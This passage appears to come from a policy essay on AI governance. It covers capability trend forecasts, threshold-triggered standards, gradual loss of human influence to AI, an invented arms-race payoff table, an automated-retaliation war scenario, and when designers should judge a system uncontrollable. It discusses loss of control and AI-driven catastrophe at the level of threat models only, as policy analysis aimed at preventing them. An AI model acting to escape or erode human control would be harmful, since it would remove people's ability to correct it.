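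The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% would still leave the three-year growth between 550-fold and 2,200-fold. A bigger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, standards writers have more time than the table implies.

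Legislators can also write standards that stay relevant for longer. A rule that names particular capabilities may be obsolete within a year, but a requirement that hospitals be able to run for a week without AI makes sense however capable AI becomes. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect automatically when a model reaches a set score on an agreed test, so that the years of argument happen before the hazard appears.

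These measures do less for the gradual scenario, where nobody knows when the loss becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which people would lose too much influence as an open research question. Until somebody answers it, a government cannot show that it would act in time. It could decide to intervene once a tenth of hospitals fail their yearly test, for example, but it would be guessing how much margin that left.

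### States that cause the hazard

Many of the controls discussed so far ultimately depend on the state, because it can change the law. But governments also buy and build AI, and compete with other governments that do the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which rely on people for defence, planning or regulation may lose power to countries that hand these jobs to AI. The strongest economies could end up in the states where people have the least influence.

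Citizens could also lose control of their governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI did their work, and could predict and suppress protests, citizens would lose their last means of resisting a government they could not vote out.

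Policies that each government regards as defensive can create a hazard between states. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically with overwhelming force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so a false alarm has the same result. Each country has a human in charge of its own system in this version, but neither country controls the mutual threats that make a malfunction so dangerous.

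Some invented figures show why a government might keep racing even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Each number is the value of an outcome to State A, and State B faces the same choice:

| | State B is careful | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A is careful | 3 | 1 |
| State A races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever State B does, State A gains 1 by racing. The same is true for State B, so both race and end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had been careful. Now suppose the two states agree on a penalty worth 2 for racing. It deters them only if:

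> chance of detection × 2 > 1

They would therefore have to catch more than half of all breaches. A treaty with heavy penalties and weak inspections could fail this test.

An analyst can still find controllers here, partly because a state is not a single actor. Legislatures, courts and auditors can constrain a defence ministry, but the analysis counts them as controllers of the ministry's AI only if that AI is inside the boundary. The American state laws leave it outside because they do not count risks from lawful federal activities. Countries can also constrain one another, as members of a stronger Manchester Compact would. Barrett and colleagues' diagrams include such sideways connections between control systems.

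Agreement on such constraints may be hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method can combine every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and still meet certain fairness conditions. The theorem does not rule out agreement where preferences already overlap. Two governments that disagree about nearly every rule for AI might still agree that a faulty sensor must not start a war. It would be much harder to persuade a government to slow down if it expected to win the race and believed it could control what it built.

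### Systems that nobody should build

An analyst may conclude that no arrangement of controllers would work. Barrett and colleagues say that modelling an uncontrollable system can still help designers see that it is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. They also say their framework is meant only to organise thinking about control if more capable systems exist, not to answer whether anyone should train or deploy them. The two statements are compatible if the analyst reports that the system is uncontrollable and someone else decides whether to build it, but that finding must then reach someone with the power to act on it.

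Failing to find a workable control structure does not prove that none exists, because another analyst might think of one. The timing condition can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. If a model could do irreversible harm within ten minutes, and people would need at least an hour to understand what it was doing, no control that waits for a human decision can prevent the harm. The designers would have to remove the capability, block the harm in advance or abandon the project. A finding that a system is controllable deserves more caution than it might receive, since Barrett and colleagues accept that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

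The developer could act with the least disruption, before training, when nobody yet depends on the model. But it would also bear most of the losses from stopping, and a competitor might go ahead anyway. A regulator could stop every company in its jurisdiction if the law allowed this, which the three American state laws do not. A legislature could grant that power, perhaps with a rule requiring developers to present a credible control structure before they train a model above a certain size. This rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator would not have to show that control was impossible.

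The gradual scenario has no single machine that someone could decline to build, so the finding would apply to particular decisions that are hard to reverse. One example is a ministry's plan to dismiss the last staff who can calculate benefits without AI. The minister could cancel that plan whatever other countries were doing.

The finding could change a race between competing states. In the invented example, State A raced because winning was worth 4. If both governments came to believe that the winner would lose control of its system, with disastrous results for everyone, racing would be worth nothing to either. Being careful together would still be worth 3, so neither could gain by breaking the agreement. However, a government would have good reason to doubt the finding if it came from a rival that wanted it to slow down. The analysts would probably have to come from both countries and let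 each government check their work.
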